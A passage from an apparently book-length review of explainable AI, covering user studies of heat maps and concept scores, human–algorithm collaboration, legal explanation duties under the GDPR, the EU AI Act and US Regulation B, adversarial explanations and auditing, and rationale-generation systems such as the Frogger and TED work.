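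In their user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a model of dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible irrelevant signals and told the other nothing. Participants saw a heat map, scores for concepts that people had named in advance (a method called TCAV), the most influential training images, or no explanation. The median ratings were:

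| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw heat maps or concept scores gave the flawed model a median rating of 3 and the sound one a median of 4, so the explanations may have raised some doubt. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked without a warning, because participants never clearly rejected the flawed model. That is slightly harsher than the ratings support, but a lukewarm rating would not necessarily stop a hospital from using the model. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores gave the flawed model a median rating below 3.

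Heat maps can also raise false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues put a tag on X-rays and gave them to a sound model that ignored the tag. The heat maps still resembled the pattern expected from a model that relied on it, so someone looking for the tag could reject a good model. For X-rays of hands, the similarity was between 0.46 and 0.61, depending on the method, on a scale where 1 means identical images. When a model did rely on the tag, the heat maps gave no clear sign of this flaw unless there were tagged images to inspect.

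*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown flaws in models. It tests this by computationally comparing explanations from flawed and sound models. This comparison can show that the explanations differ, but not that a person would notice the difference.

### Facts that only the reader has

In all these cases, the information about the flaw was in the model. A reader may also know something that the model was never given, such as the reason for an applicant's missed payments. To use that knowledge well, she has to realise that the model's estimate doesn't already include it.

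In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) asked 664 people to predict the sale prices of 24 houses. Participants saw eight facts about each house and a model's prediction. The model used only five of those facts, leaving out the quality of the materials, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating. Its accuracy was about 70 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for a version that used all eight.

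The researchers told one group nothing about the gap, told another about it once at the start, and reminded a third with every house. After 12 practice houses with feedback, everyone predicted the prices of 12 more. On average, their predictions were $17,841 closer to the true price than the model's. The advantage was $17,466 without prompts, $15,560 with one prompt and $20,226 with repeated reminders, but neither kind of prompt significantly improved accuracy.

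The reminders did change how experienced participants worked. Without reminders, they often dismissed the model, and one said its predictions were useless because it was missing information. With constant reminders, they were more likely to start from the model's prediction and adjust it. One participant "assumed the model is taking an average stance" on the missing facts, then raised or lowered the price. The single prompt made less experienced participants' predictions worse, perhaps because they knew something was missing but not how much to adjust for it.

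The prompts may have added little because the task was easy to learn without them. Across all groups, 80 per cent of participants mentioned using at least one of the facts the model lacked. There were only eight facts, and participants saw the true price after each practice house. A loan officer does not find out whether the applicants she refuses would have repaid.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, identify a specific mistake that people make when they know something an algorithm doesn't. They take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, with the same weight every time:

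$$\hat y=w\,\hat y_{\text{own}}+(1-w)\,\hat y_{\text{algorithm}}$$

For example, suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 units for each of two products. A manager knows that a rival has stopped selling the first, which will add 40 sales, but knows nothing special about the second. On her own, she would guess 140 and 80. If she always averages her guess with the algorithm's prediction, she will settle on 120 and 90. She should have used her own guess for the first product and the algorithm's prediction for the second, which would give 140 and 100.

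In their first experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products, and this habit increased their error by 20 to 61 per cent. In the second, the researchers told people which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it used them, and error fell by 25 per cent. In the third, the researchers encouraged people to adjust the algorithm's prediction only for information the algorithm lacked, and error fell by 34 per cent.

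A list of the model's inputs is much simpler than a SHAP explanation and may be more useful to a reader who wants to know which of her own facts the model did not have. If an explanation mentions only the three most important inputs, she cannot tell whether the model also used a fourth.

Some facts that the model lacks are also less informative than they look. The type of heating was a good predictor of house prices by itself, but it added less than one percentage point to the model's accuracy, because the other inputs already carried much of the same information. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, who found that radiologists overlooked this kind of overlap between their own information and the AI's, and gave the AI's too little weight by comparison. The researchers conclude that, unless training or design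 can correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI.

Outside experiments, people do use information that an algorithm lacks. Holstein and colleagues cite research on staff at a child-maltreatment hotline, who combined an algorithm's risk score with what callers told them. This helped them avoid missing some children at risk. In interviews, however, the staff were unsure which information the algorithm already had and wanted more help working this out.

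### After the explanation has gone

A wrong explanation can do harm even after people stop using the AI. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers varied whether explanations were correct. In one, incorrect explanations made people less accurate at identifying birds with AI support, especially if they were not experts. In another, people learned to classify architectural styles with written explanations, and those given incorrect ones did worse both with the AI and later on their own. They may have learned false rules about the styles, although according to the review, these studies measured people's accuracy, not what they understood about the model.

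Correct explanations don't necessarily leave people with useful knowledge. In an image-classification experiment, *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) found that explanations considerably improved people's performance while they had the AI's help, but did not notably improve their long-term learning. Participants also tended to copy the AI's wrong answers.

Conversations with a language model may have a similar effect. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had people judge news items, discuss them with an AI that presented evidence, and later judge new items alone. The AI's help improved their immediate performance by 21 per cent, but their unaided performance on new items declined by 15.3 per cent over time. This is only indirect evidence about explainers, because the AI was arguing about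 the news, not explaining another model's decision. But a language model that explains a refusal can be just as fluent, and the reader is even less able to check what it says.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports a better result from a different kind of explanation. Most explanations give reasons only for the AI's choice. A contrastive explanation is based on a prediction of what the person would have chosen and explains why the AI's choice differs, so it addresses the mistake they were about to make. For a loan officer who assumes that a smaller loan is always safer, such an explanation would compare the €1,500 loan with the €3,500 one, which would help her only if the comparison were true.

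## Explanations owed by law and given by an interested party

Lenders in Europe and the United States must give reasons for many refusals, even if none of their staff understand the model. The lender or its supplier usually writes the explanation, and may not want the applicant to learn anything that would help her challenge the decision.

### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. Lawyers disagreed about whether this was a right to an explanation until February 2025, when the EU's Court of Justice held that it was. The case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, concerned a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month.

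An Austrian phone company refused a customer, known in the judgment as CK, a contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy. When CK asked for the reasoning, the firm sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing and said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The Austrian court saw clear signs that this information did not match the facts, because the profile the phone company relied on must have led to the opposite result.

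An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK needed much more, including her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The firm would also have to provide the scores that the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account.

The CJEU instead held that CK was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The firm could not use complexity as an excuse, and CK had to be able to understand which of her personal data it had used. The CJEU added that the Austrian court could accept a statement of the extent to which different data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual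 explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

The word "actually" requires the explanation to be faithful to the model, while "concise" and "intelligible" limit how much of a complicated model it can cover. A counterfactual can meet both requirements because it can be short and exactly true. But if it mentions only income, the applicant won't learn that the model also used her address. A bank would be safer giving her a list of the inputs as well.

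The main purpose of the explanation is to help people use their other GDPR rights, which include giving their side, contesting the decision and having a human intervene. These rights let an applicant add context. If the bank tells her that two missed payments counted against her, she can reply that she was in hospital. The explainer needs no information about the hospital stay, but it must report accurately that the missed payments mattered.

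The duty to explain can fall on a rating firm as well as on the company that turns the customer away. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier 2023 ruling that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, the rating firm could argue that it had only supplied a number.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that trade secrets protected it from having to disclose more. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

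### A second right with an unclear starting date

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers some decisions in which a human also takes part. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the organisation using the AI system must explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken" to the person affected. This right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit scoring, if the decision significantly affects someone in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

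Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, argues that this may limit its practical effect, since the GDPR already offers an equivalent. But the GDPR right is aimed at decisions that a computer makes alone. If a loan officer reads the 14 per cent estimate, considers the rest of the file and refuses the loan, the applicant may have a better claim under Article 86.

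It is unclear whether she can use Article 86 yet. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave the starting date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026, however, the European Union postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date and lists the exceptions. Article 86 is not among them, so on a literal reading it already applies.

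The postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), these rules will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until then. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III, and that the list already exists.

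Another amended provision favours the bank. For high-risk systems that enter service before the postponed rules start, the Act applies to operators only if they later significantly change the design. This covers every credit model now in use, so a bank that does not significantly change its model might owe no explanation under Article 86 even after December 2027. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. None of this affects the GDPR right.

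Article 86 also leaves open how detailed the explanation must be. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it must be detailed enough for people to challenge the decision effectively. That standard would bring the article close to the CJEU's reading of the GDPR.

### American credit notices

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. In its official interpretation of the regulation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored", and advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

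The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Under the interpretation, a notice may state, for example, "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". This can leave an applicant worse informed than she realises. In John-Mathews's French experiment, applicants would have improved their chances by asking for a larger loan. An American notice in that case could accurately give "loan amount" as the reason, but most readers would probably respond by asking for a smaller loan.

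Regulation B's sample forms list common reasons, but the official commentary (in a copy CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026) warns lenders not simply to tick the closest one. For instance, a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

The Bureau published two circulars applying these rules to complex models. In announcing the first, CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even if they rely on complex algorithms. In the second, released in September 2023, CFPB (2024) said that lenders using AI could not rely on the sample reasons when these were not the real ones.

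The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, the Bureau decided not to enforce or rely on them during a review.

The duty remains, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted. The Bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, but refusal notices are not among the three main areas of change listed by Financial Services Perspectives (2026). The Bureau's plain statement that a complicated model is no excuse is gone, and lenders may also expect less federal enforcement.

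One of the April changes does affect how people can prove discrimination. The Bureau now holds that the Act does not make lenders liable for disparate impact, meaning policies that harm one group more than another without intent to discriminate. Comparing refusal rates, as Norvig proposed, may still reveal a problem, but an unequal result alone is no longer enough to prove discrimination under this Act. The reasons lenders give individual applicants therefore matter more, although a lender that discriminates on purpose has the most to gain from giving false ones.

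Even an honest lender has some choice about which reasons to report. The official interpretation accepts several ways of picking them from a scoring system, including comparing the applicant with everyone who applied or only with people who narrowly passed. Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for income and 15 for debt. If all applicants average 35 for income and 20 for debt, she falls further below average on income, so that is the main reason. If those who narrowly passed average 22 for income and 24 for debt, the main reason is her debt. SHAP's results similarly depend on the comparison group.

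### Explaining the model and explaining the decision

The three laws require different things:

| Law | Who must explain | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Whoever made the automated decision, which can be a rating firm | Which personal data they used, and the procedure they actually applied |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system | The system's role, and the main elements of the decision |
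| Regulation B | The lender | The principal reasons, from the factors it actually considered or scored |

A post-hoc explainer is best suited to duties that concern the model. It may be able to explain why the applicant's estimate was 14 per cent, but not why the bank refuses everyone above 10 per cent. That limit isn't part of the model. Managers may have set it after heavy losses, or to match a competitor, and the only way to find out is to ask the bank's staff or check its records.

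Explanations of the model and of the decision can even support opposite outcomes. Suppose the model estimates another applicant's risk at 8 per cent, low enough for a loan, but a loan officer refuses because she has heard that his employer is about to close. A perfectly faithful explanation of the model would list reasons to lend him the money. Regulation B seems to cover this case, since the employer's closure is a factor the lender "considered", and under Article 86 it would surely be a main element of the decision. The bank must get that reason from the loan officer, because its explainer has no access to it.

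A bank could also use the wider duty to avoid the narrower one. It could describe its review committee, lending policy and appeals process at length, and add only that an AI system "supported" the decision. This might all be true, but the applicant would not discover that the model had counted another customer's missed payments as hers. She needs the bank to explain both the model, so that she can find errors in its inputs, and the decision, so that she can learn what people did with the model's estimate.

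### When the explainer has a stake in the answer

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative from adversarial settings. In a cooperative setting, the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it want the same thing, so both want to know if the explanation is misleading. This is the case when developers look for faults in their own model, or when a company works with doctors on software to detect skin cancer.

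In an adversarial setting, the party giving an explanation and the party receiving it have conflicting interests. A bank that refuses an applicant knows that the applicant could use its explanation to argue that the refusal was discriminatory, so it has an incentive to give one that is hard to contest. University admissions, job applications and bail decisions can create the same conflict. Bordt and colleagues point out that much technical research assumes cooperation, whereas the legal debate is mostly about adversarial cases.

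The bank can protect itself without lying. It can choose among LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals, which often disagree, and each method has its own settings, such as the comparison group or the measure of distance. No accepted standard identifies one correct combination. The bank can therefore produce several explanations with respectable methods and send the one that causes it the least trouble.

A simple calculation shows how much this freedom is worth. If each explanation has a probability $p$ of leaving out an inconvenient factor, and the bank tries $n$ independent explanations, the chance that at least one leaves it out is:

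$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of producing an explanation convenient for the bank, five independent attempts give it an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one. The real figure would usually be lower, because explanations of the same model tend to overlap. But the applicant sees only one letter and cannot tell how many other explanations the bank discarded.

Explanations can also be deliberately deceptive. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) cites several studies in which researchers made explanations that hid a model's discriminatory behaviour.

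Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations of individual decisions are "pointless or even harmful" in adversarial settings. They argue that a society unwilling to give the users of opaque models this much discretion should forbid those models and require ones that people can read. Their argument is strong against feature scores and surrogates, because neither gives the applicant anything she can hold the bank to. It is weaker against a counterfactual that the bank has to honour. If the bank promises her a loan once her debt falls by £5,000, she can pay off that amount and apply again. But the bank can still choose which counterfactual to offer, and it is unlikely to offer one about her sex or race.

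### What an outsider can check

CK discovered the problem with her explanation because she had received a good score but an unfavorable decision. Most false explanations would be consistent with the decision, so an outsider would need other evidence to detect them.

Applicants could pool what they have received. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) analyses a framework in which an auditor or a group of users collects the decisions and explanations that a company has given to many people and checks whether they are consistent. If one applicant's letter gives a simple rule that is meant to hold for people similar to her, the auditor can find those people in the collection and see whether the rule matches the decisions they received.

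This works only if the collection contains enough similar people. If a share $\lambda$ of all applicants falls within the range that an explanation covers, the auditor needs about $1/\lambda$ applicants to expect even one. Suppose the values of each input are evenly spread and independent of each other, and the explanation covers a fifth of each input's range. Then, for $d$ inputs:

$$\lambda=\left(\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^d$$

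With five inputs, the auditor would need about 3,100 applicants to find one who was similar enough. With ten, she would need nearly 10 million. Real applicants cluster together, which helps, but one match is far too few to test a rule meant to be right 95 per cent of the time.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of queries an auditor needs can become impractically large, especially for models with many inputs. Audits get harder as each explanation covers a narrower range, yet narrow explanations are often the most accurate. The researchers warn that for complex models, giving each person a decision and an explanation may not be enough to show that the explanations weren't made up.

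An inspector who can submit invented applicants has a much easier job, because she can create similar people instead of waiting to find them, and she can check a counterfactual with a single run. The CJEU's solution for trade secrets could help, because a court or authority can examine information that the applicant cannot see. But the inspector must still know that the model she is testing is the one that made the decision.

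Cryptography can help with that. The bank publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's parameters, so that it cannot swap in another model later without anyone noticing. With each decision, it supplies zero-knowledge proofs, which show that it did a calculation correctly but do not reveal the secret numbers involved. One proof can show that the committed model produced the applicant's estimate, and another that a particular explanation method, applied to the same model, produced her explanation. In *ExpProof* (2025), Yadav, Laufer, Boneh and Chaudhuri developed such a system for versions of LIME that explain neural networks and random forests.

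Such proofs would stop a bank from using one model for decisions and a more respectable one for explanations. They would also leave a lot unproved:

- The data about the applicant may be wrong, because the proof only shows what the model did with them.
- The explanation may still be unfaithful. A proof that the bank ran LIME correctly does not show that LIME's straight line fits the model.
- The bank may have tried several methods and settings before committing to the one it liked best. A regulator could prevent this by choosing them itself.
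- The model may have learned from misleading records. Proofs about the pneumonia model would confirm that asthma lowered the estimate, but would reveal nothing about intensive care.

Bordt and colleagues argue that outsiders can at best check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and that in more typical cases anyone with enough access to test the explanations would do better to test the decisions directly. This seems right for an authority looking for discrimination. It can change the applicant's race in the data, or compare error rates between groups, without reading any explanations. The applicant still needs an explanation, because she lacks that access and wants to know about her own case.

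### Whether the law should demand explanations

The legal scholars Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen think that lawmakers expect too much from explainable AI. Nicholson Price summarised their 2023 article, *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, in a 2025 review for Jotwell. Babic and Cohen call post-hoc explanations "insincere" because an explainer produces a plausible reason for a decision with no guarantee that it is the actual one. They think no such guarantee is possible. People need the explainer because the model is too complicated to understand, so anything simple enough to understand must differ from it.

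Babic and Cohen draw three consequences from this. A rejected applicant cannot rely on the explanation to learn what to change. People who compare letters may lose trust in the system if it seems to have used different rules for each of them. Nobody can use the explanation to judge whether the model's real rule is racist or sexist. Babic and Cohen would require readable models where fair procedure or democratic freedom is at stake, but accept opaque ones in areas such as medicine if they perform better.

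Their criticism applies well to surrogates but not to every explanation, since a counterfactual can be both simple and exactly true. Different letters don't always show that something is wrong. If debt matters only up to £20,000, a bank could honestly tell one applicant to reduce her debt and tell another, who owes £40,000, that a small reduction would make no difference.

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, make the opposite case. Their group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists examined when American law makes people explain themselves, and recommended holding AI systems to a similar standard for now. They found that the law varies widely in when it demands an explanation but is fairly consistent about the content. It usually wants to know whether and how certain factors affected the outcome. An explanation should therefore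 answer at least one of these questions:

1. What were the main factors in the decision?
2. Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
3. Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

Explaining which factors mattered in a decision does not require understanding the whole model. Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that AI systems should often be able to provide such explanations, though doing so sometimes takes considerable resources. Running the model again with one factor changed can show exactly whether that change alters the decision. Identifying the main factors is harder because "main" has no single meaning when factors interact, as the disputes over SHAP show.

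Explanations also take time, so Doshi-Velez and colleagues don't think society should demand them for everything. Hospitals make new doctors explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but not experienced ones. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that society generally expects an explanation when a decision affects someone else, knowing about a mistake would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect one. CK's case meets all three conditions. She lost a phone contract, a correction might have got it back, and a good score does not normally lead to a refusal.

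Sometimes the law does not rely on explanations. A company that sells a badly designed product may have to compensate people injured by the product, however good its reasons for the design. In areas such as employment and housing, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or sex can be enough to require the decision-maker to explain itself. This rule, which resembles Cofone and Strandburg's proposal for lenders with uneven error rates, puts the burden of explanation on the party that has the information.

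People are often wrong about their own reasons, as Norvig argued and Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept, so the human standard of explanation is less reassuring than it sounds. But a court can check a loan officer's explanation for refusing someone by questioning her under oath, reading her emails and comparing her other decisions. A bank that explained its model's decision only in a letter would be meeting a lower standard than its staff do. To hold the model to the same standard, a court would need to be able to run it, change its inputs and see its other decisions.

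## Explanations learned from people doing the same task

Loan officers already give reasons for their decisions in words that applicants understand. A bank could record those reasons with the loan files, then train a system to produce similar ones whenever its model approves or refuses someone. Such a reason is a *rationale*, an explanation in ordinary language like one a person would give for the same decision. LIME and SHAP start from the primary model and are meant to make its behaviour readable. Rationales are already readable, but connecting them to the model is difficult.

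### Thinking aloud at Frogger

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, tried this with Frogger, an arcade game in which the player guides a frog past moving cars and then across a river on floating logs. A program can learn to play by trial and error, estimating a numerical value for each possible move. "This move had the highest value" would be a faithful explanation of its choice, but would mean little to most people. The researchers built an explainer as follows:

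1. Twelve people played the game while saying what they were thinking. They matched their transcribed remarks to their moves, producing 225 pairs of an action and a reason.
2. The researchers used these pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules that generates a suitable sentence for each kind of situation.
3. The grammar generated a sentence for every possible combination of a starting position, a move and the resulting position.
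4. A neural network of the kind then common in machine translation learned to turn these combinations into the sentences.

The network therefore learned from the grammar's sentences, which only resembled what the players had said. This gave the researchers a right answer to score against. For each test situation, they found the grammar sentence closest to the network's output and checked whether it came from the right rule. The table compares the network with always using the most common rule:

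| Share of the map filled with cars or logs | Network's accuracy | Most common rule |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 77.7% | 16.8% |
| 50% | 68.7% | 20.4% |
| 75% | 80.0% | 17.8% |

These scores of up to 80 per cent measure how well the network learned the grammar. They do not show how often its sentences gave a program's real reason for moving, because the grammar contained no information about how any program chooses its moves.

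The researchers also asked 53 people to imagine depending on robots to fetch food through a dangerous area. Three robots behaved identically, but one gave rationales, one announced its moves ("I will move right") and one displayed numbers. Participants were most satisfied with the rationales and least satisfied with the numbers. One participant felt able to get into the first robot's mind, although its sentences came from a network trained to sound like human players. The comparison also favored the rationales, since neither of the other robots gave a reason that a non-expert could use.

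### One explanation for two different programs

The Frogger explainer receives the position before the move, $s_1$, the move itself, $a$, and the position afterwards, $s_2$. Its rationale $r$ is a function of those three things:

$$r=g(s_1,a,s_2)$$

One program might move right whenever a car approaches from the left, while another moves right on every third turn, regardless of what is happening. If a car approaches from the left on the third turn, both programs move right and receive the same rationale, such as "I moved right to avoid the car", which is true only of the first program.

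Removing the car and rerunning both programs would reveal the difference, because only the second would still move. LIME and SHAP rely on experiments of this kind, but the Frogger explainer does not run them. However, the explainer is given the position after the move, which the program did not have when it chose, so it could make a lucky move sound well planned.

Ehsan and colleagues accept that their rationales need not reflect how the program reached its decision. They offer the rationales as a fast, accessible form of explanation, and suggest adding other methods where people need more accuracy.

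### Players' own words

In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) repeated the work without the grammar. The game paused for ten seconds after each move so players could explain it aloud. Sixty players explained more than 2,000 moves, and the network learned directly from their sentences. The researchers also replaced the word "rationalization" with "rationale", partly because the earlier term suggests making excuses.

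They asked 128 people to rate explanations of five moves. Each move came with the network's rationale, a random remark from the collection, and a player's explanation that three researchers had chosen as the best. The network's rationales scored well above the random remarks and below the best human ones. But human players had made all five moves, so these ratings do not show how well the network explains a machine's decisions.

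The researchers trained one version of the network on only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog and another on the whole board. For the same move to the right, the first version generated an explanation about cars to the left and in front, while the second generated one about getting closer to the centre to have more time to react.

In another study, of 65 people, 48 said the whole-board rationales gave them more confidence in the program, and 15 chose the others. Most also preferred the whole-board version for explaining mistakes and surprising moves. They liked that it seemed to look ahead, and one participant thought that knowing the program's plans would make it easier to catch mistakes early.

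That confidence could be misplaced. The researchers had found that a program could learn to play well with a limited view of the board. If the whole-board network explained such a program's moves, it might cite context the program lacked, such as a truck outside the program's view. Readers might then expect the program to avoid distant dangers it could not detect.

### One model for the decision and the reason

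An alternative is to train the primary model to give reasons itself. Hind, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *TED*, compare this to training a new loan officer, whose supervisor shows her sample applications with the right decision and the reason for each. Their IBM system, Teaching Explanations for Decisions, likewise needs the inputs $X$, the decision $Y$ and the reason $E$ for every training example.

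An encoding step combines each decision and reason into a single label:

| Decision | Reason | Combined label |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Income too low | 1 |
| Refuse | Too much debt | 2 |
| Approve | Good repayment record | 3 |

An ordinary learning algorithm then trains a model to predict the combined label. If the model predicts label 2 for a new applicant, a decoding step turns the label back into "refuse" and "too much debt". A bank cannot add this method to a model it already uses, because it has to train the model on the combined labels.

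The researchers first tested TED on noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). A program labelled 4,520 positions with a move and a reason, using four rules: win if possible, otherwise block the opponent, otherwise threaten to win, otherwise take an empty square. Nine squares and four reasons gave 36 combined labels. On about 450 positions kept back for testing, a small neural network predicted the move correctly 97.4 per cent of the time and the reason 96.3 per cent of the time. A network trained without reasons got 96.5 per cent of the moves right, a difference of about four positions.

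The second test used about 10,000 applications for credit secured on homes, with records of which borrowers later fell at least 90 days behind. The data contained no reasons, so the researchers generated them from two short rules for recognising good borrowers. The rules set thresholds for the number of accounts in good standing, an outside credit score and the share of available credit already in use. There were eight possible reasons, two for good borrowers and six for bad ones.

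The rules matched borrowers' actual outcomes only 72 per cent of the time. TED requires the reasons and decisions to agree, so the researchers changed the recorded outcome wherever it contradicted the rules, which must have affected roughly 28 per cent of borrowers. A random forest trained on the altered data predicted the reason correctly 99.4 per cent of the time and the outcome 99.6 per cent of the time. When trained without the reasons, it predicted the outcome correctly 99.2 per cent of the time.

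This mainly shows that a random forest can relearn two short rules, and Hind and colleagues acknowledge that the figures may be artificially high. If a lender's reasons were that simple, it could follow Rudin's advice and use the rules directly.

Categories made by a person were much harder to learn. *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* (Codella, Hind and colleagues, 2019) used 2,600 images of skin lesions with three possible diagnoses. A non-expert had sorted the images into 47 groups by appearance, and these groups served as the reasons. A model trained only on diagnoses got 70 per cent of them right. Of the versions that also learned the groups, the one that predicted groups best got 45 per cent of the groups and 65 per cent of the diagnoses right. The one that diagnosed best got 34 per cent of the groups and 73 per cent of the diagnoses right.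 Similar appearance is a crude substitute for a doctor's reason, so real reasons might be easier or harder to learn.

### Whether joint training makes the reason faithful

Joint training keeps the decision and the reason consistent, provided the training examples are consistent. With the labels above, the model could not refuse someone and give her good repayment record as the reason. But the stated reason may misdescribe what the model used to decide.

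Suppose nearly all the low-income applicants in the training files live in three postcodes. The model might learn to predict "refuse, income too low" from those postcodes and ignore income. The bank would then tell a low-paid applicant from one of them that it refused her because her income was too low. Her income would indeed be low, but a higher one would not have changed the result. The bank could discover this by raising the income in her file and running the model again. Hind and colleagues report no test of this kind. They describe TED as replicating a human expert's reasoning and say it does not try to probe the model's.

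Because TED's list of reasons is fixed, an auditor can read every reason the system could give before it makes any decisions. But if the model learns to use a proxy for race, no item on the list will reveal it, and a refused applicant will receive one of the acceptable reasons.

The people who write the reasons may also know things that are missing from the model's inputs, so their reasons can preserve context that querying a model would not reveal. TED allows this, since a reason need not refer to those inputs. If doctors had labelled the old pneumonia records, they might have written "low risk because she went straight to intensive care" for patients with asthma. The model would then learn to repeat this for new asthma patients, including those still in the waiting room. The statement would be false for those patients, but it could alert a doctor that the low estimate depended on immediate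 intensive care.

### Sentences about X-rays

Doctors routinely act on written reports from radiologists they have never met. In *Producing radiologist-quality reports for interpretable artificial intelligence*, Gale, Carneiro and colleagues (2018) trained a network to write similar sentences explaining the output of a model that detected hip fractures. Their dataset contained 50,363 X-rays with 4,010 fractures.

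The original reports varied too much in wording for the network to imitate well, so a radiologist labelled each fracture with a few standard terms for features such as how far the bone had moved and whether it had broken into several pieces. A fixed template with a 26-word vocabulary turned these terms into sentences. The new network then learned to produce the sentences from the activations of the detection model, which stayed unchanged.

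The same radiologist reviewed 200 fractures and judged that the generated sentences described the type of fracture appropriately in 98 per cent of cases and its location in 90 per cent, compared with 78 and 99 per cent for the original reports. Five doctors also rated explanations for 30 fractures, giving heat maps an average of 4.4 out of 10, sentences 7.0, and the two together 8.8. Every case was a real fracture, so these ratings do not show whether the sentences would help a doctor reject a false diagnosis.

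Oakden-Rayner, one of the researchers, describes the work from a radiologist's point of view in *Explain yourself, machine. Producing simple text descriptions for AI interpretability*. He argues that people are black boxes even to themselves, yet doctors accept radiologists' reports as sufficient. He also finds it reassuring that the detection model had learned details such as bone displacement without being trained on them. However, finding those details in the activations does not show that the model used them to detect fractures. Its decision could have depended on a hospital's tag even if the text network described the bone accurately.

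The sentences are still useful because a doctor can compare them with the X-ray. Oakden-Rayner's example is a report that places a metacarpal, a hand bone, in the foot. A reader can spot that error without knowing how the radiologist made it. The sentences work best as justifications for the diagnosis, whether or not they explain the model.

Oakden-Rayner used a template because the full reports that models wrote in 2018 were mostly gibberish. Current models do far better. According to Harrison.ai's *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), reviewers rated an earlier model's draft reports clinically acceptable in 65.4 per cent of evaluations, compared with 79.6 per cent for radiologists' own reports.

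*MSK-LLaVA* (2026) describes a model that can write a report from up to eight X-rays of bones and joints. With its help, three doctors who were not radiologists detected 94.3 per cent of fractures, up from 76.6 per cent, with no significant increase in false alarms. Because the model provided the finding and the description together, the study cannot show how much the description contributed.

### Arguing for an answer already given

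The Frogger players explained moves they had just made, but in other collections people explained answers that somebody else had supplied. For *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) collected about 42,000 explanations of answers to questions about photographs and about 54,000 of what people in photographs were doing.

*Attentive Explanations* (2017) reports that writers for the first collection saw the picture, the question and the answer. Writers for the second were told the correct activity and completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because". Both groups were therefore justifying answers they had been given, and may not have reached the same answers by themselves.

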